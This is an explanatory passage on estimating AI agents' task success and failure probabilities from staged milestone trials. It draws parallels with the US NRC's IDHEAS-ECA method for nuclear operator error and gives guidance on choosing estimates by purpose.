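When an agent fails every trial at every milestone, its estimated success rate is zero, and the evaluator needs an upper bound instead. In a test by Phuong and colleagues on implementing a research paper, two early Gemini models each failed all ten trials at all four milestones. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) worked out what an evaluator can conclude from such results.

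Forty failed complete runs would give a 97.5% upper bound of about 8.8% on the success rate. If the agent must pass all four milestones in one attempt, and its rates from the prepared starting points hold in practice, the forty failed stage trials give an upper bound of 0.006%, or about one in 16,600. This bound is much lower because an agent with an 8.8% chance at each milestone would have to succeed four times in a row.

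But an agent may have many attempts, and then the bound depends on how much progress it loses when it fails. Suppose the chance of passing each milestone is 8.8%, and the agent can make 100 attempts at single milestones. If each failure sends it back to the beginning, its chance of finishing is about 0.6%. If it keeps every milestone it has passed, its chance is about 98%. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate that the test record supports a bound of 1% on the chance of completion for 185 attempts if the agent starts again after each failure, but for only ten if it keeps its progress. A reassuring test result could therefore no longer apply if a user restores the agent's saved work after every failure.

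The bound also fails if success at different milestones has a common cause. Suppose that in 1% of cases the agent happens upon an approach that works at every milestone, and that otherwise it always fails. Each milestone then has a 1% success rate, and so does the complete task, whether it has two milestones or four. Multiplying the rates for two milestones would give 0.01%. Trials from prepared states cannot detect this because each tests only one milestone. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues state that their calculation assumes, without testing, that the rates carry over.

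### A few critical tasks in a nuclear plant

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has adopted a similar compromise for human operators. In 2006 its commissioners directed the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to work with the staff and outside parties to propose either a single HRA model or guidance on when to use each model. According to the NRC (2021), the staff chose to build a single model, IDHEAS, and derive methods from it for particular purposes. *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* (Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, 2022) describes the method for assessing events and plant conditions.

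The analyst starts with a human failure event and writes an account of how the situation would develop, including anything that might mislead or distract the crew. The analyst then picks out the critical tasks, which are the parts of the action that must succeed. For each of these, the analyst considers up to five ways of failing:

- The crew does not detect the relevant information.
- The crew misunderstands the situation.
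- The crew makes the wrong decision.
- Someone carries out the action wrongly.
- Separate teams fail to coordinate.

The conditions at the plant, which the analyst describes using 20 performance shaping factors, determine a probability for each way of failing. If these probabilities are h₁, h₂ and so on, the chance of at least one such failure is

P_c = 1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…

The crew may also do everything correctly but too slowly. The analyst estimates the distributions of the time available and the time required, and from them calculates P_t, the probability that the crew runs out of time. The HEP for the whole event is

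P = 1 − (1 − P_c)(1 − P_t)

In an example with invented numbers, a crew must decide to start bleed and feed and then open the valves and start the pumps. In deciding, the crew has a 0.01 chance of missing the signs, a 0.05 chance of misunderstanding them and a 0.02 chance of choosing wrongly. The chance of an error with the valves and pumps is 0.002. P_c is then 1 − 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.998, or 0.080. If the chance of running out of time is 0.03, the HEP is 0.108.

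This arrangement avoids some of the problems of both styles. Diagnosis is a separate term in the calculation, so analysts are less likely to omit it as the ASEP teams did at Halden. Dependence also matters less because there are so few probabilities to combine. In the example, no pattern of dependence could take P_c below 0.05 or above 0.082. The finely divided analyses at Ispra left much more room for error.

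The estimates still depend heavily on analysts' judgement. The NRC warns that analysts who skip the written account may choose the wrong ways of failing or count the same condition twice, and that different analysts will then get different results. Analysts can also multiply by a factor for recovery, but in 2022 the detailed guidance on choosing that factor was still to come. The simulator studies at Halden and in the United States finished before IDHEAS-ECA existed, so they are not evidence of its accuracy.

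NRC staff use the method when they review applications to change a plant's licence, assess incidents and judge the importance of inspection findings. *Base Standardized Plant Analysis Risk (SPAR) Model Human Failure Event Application* (Hunter, Pan and colleagues, 2023) describes applying it to the human failure events in the NRC's own plant risk models.

### Choosing an estimate by its purpose

The procedure below is an inference from the evidence on operators and agents, not an established standard. It starts with what the evaluator wants to know.

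| Purpose | What to measure | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a fix | Where complete runs fail, stage by stage | The cause may lie in an earlier stage |
| Predicting a task that the evaluator can run | The share of complete runs that fail | The test tasks may differ from those in use |
| Projecting to a task too long to run | Stage rates from states that agents reach, and complete runs at several shorter lengths | The error may grow with length |
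| Bounding a rare failure | Complete runs if enough are affordable, otherwise stages on each path to the failure | An unlisted path, a shared cause or repeated attempts |

To find a fix, the evaluator should test a weak stage both from the states that agents reach and from a clean start. In the PDF example the success rates were 80% from the states reached and 90% from a clean start, so half of the failures at that stage would remain even with a perfect report. Preventing the other half would require better work earlier in the run. Checking whether the agent got far enough to use the ability in question also helps. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026), a study of security agents, found that Gemini 2.5 Flash appeared to be poor at reusing information mostly because it had never obtained the information.

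When the evaluator can run the task itself, the share of complete runs that fail is enough, and stages add nothing to the prediction.

Projecting to a longer task requires more caution. The error rate in the Hanoi puzzle hardly changed with length, but for most tasks the evaluator should first compare the product with complete runs at several lengths. Agreement at the shortest length is not enough, since the product in *APIFlow-Bench* was almost exactly right for two subtasks but 33 points too low for twenty. If the gap keeps changing with length, the evaluator has no sound basis for a single projected figure.

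For a rare failure, a few thousand complete runs are preferable if the evaluator can do that many, because the result does not depend on having listed every path to the failure. Otherwise, the evaluator can save states along each known path and estimate the stages separately. This staged estimate is an upper bound only if the list of paths is complete and the rates measured for each stage hold in actual use. The evaluator should also report how many attempts the agent gets and whether it keeps its progress between them.

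An evaluator who relies on a product should check it against some complete runs. As with pᴺ, a product that is too low suggests recovery or harmless errors, though agents may also be succeeding by other routes. A product that is too high suggests damage from earlier stages, a missing stage or a time limit. The comparison needs a fair number of trials. With 100 trials per stage and 200 complete runs, the gap between 77% and 68% has a standard error of about five points, so it could be chance. With 400 of each, the standard error is about three points and the gap is hard to dismiss as chance. The evaluator should also compare individual tasks, because errors in opposite directions can cancel across tasks.

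If the final outcome is too rare to observe, the evaluator can apply the same check at an earlier milestone. With three stages that each have a 10% pass rate, about ten of 1,000 complete runs should pass the second milestone. If forty do, the stage rates are wrong by that point, and the evaluator should not trust their product for the whole task.
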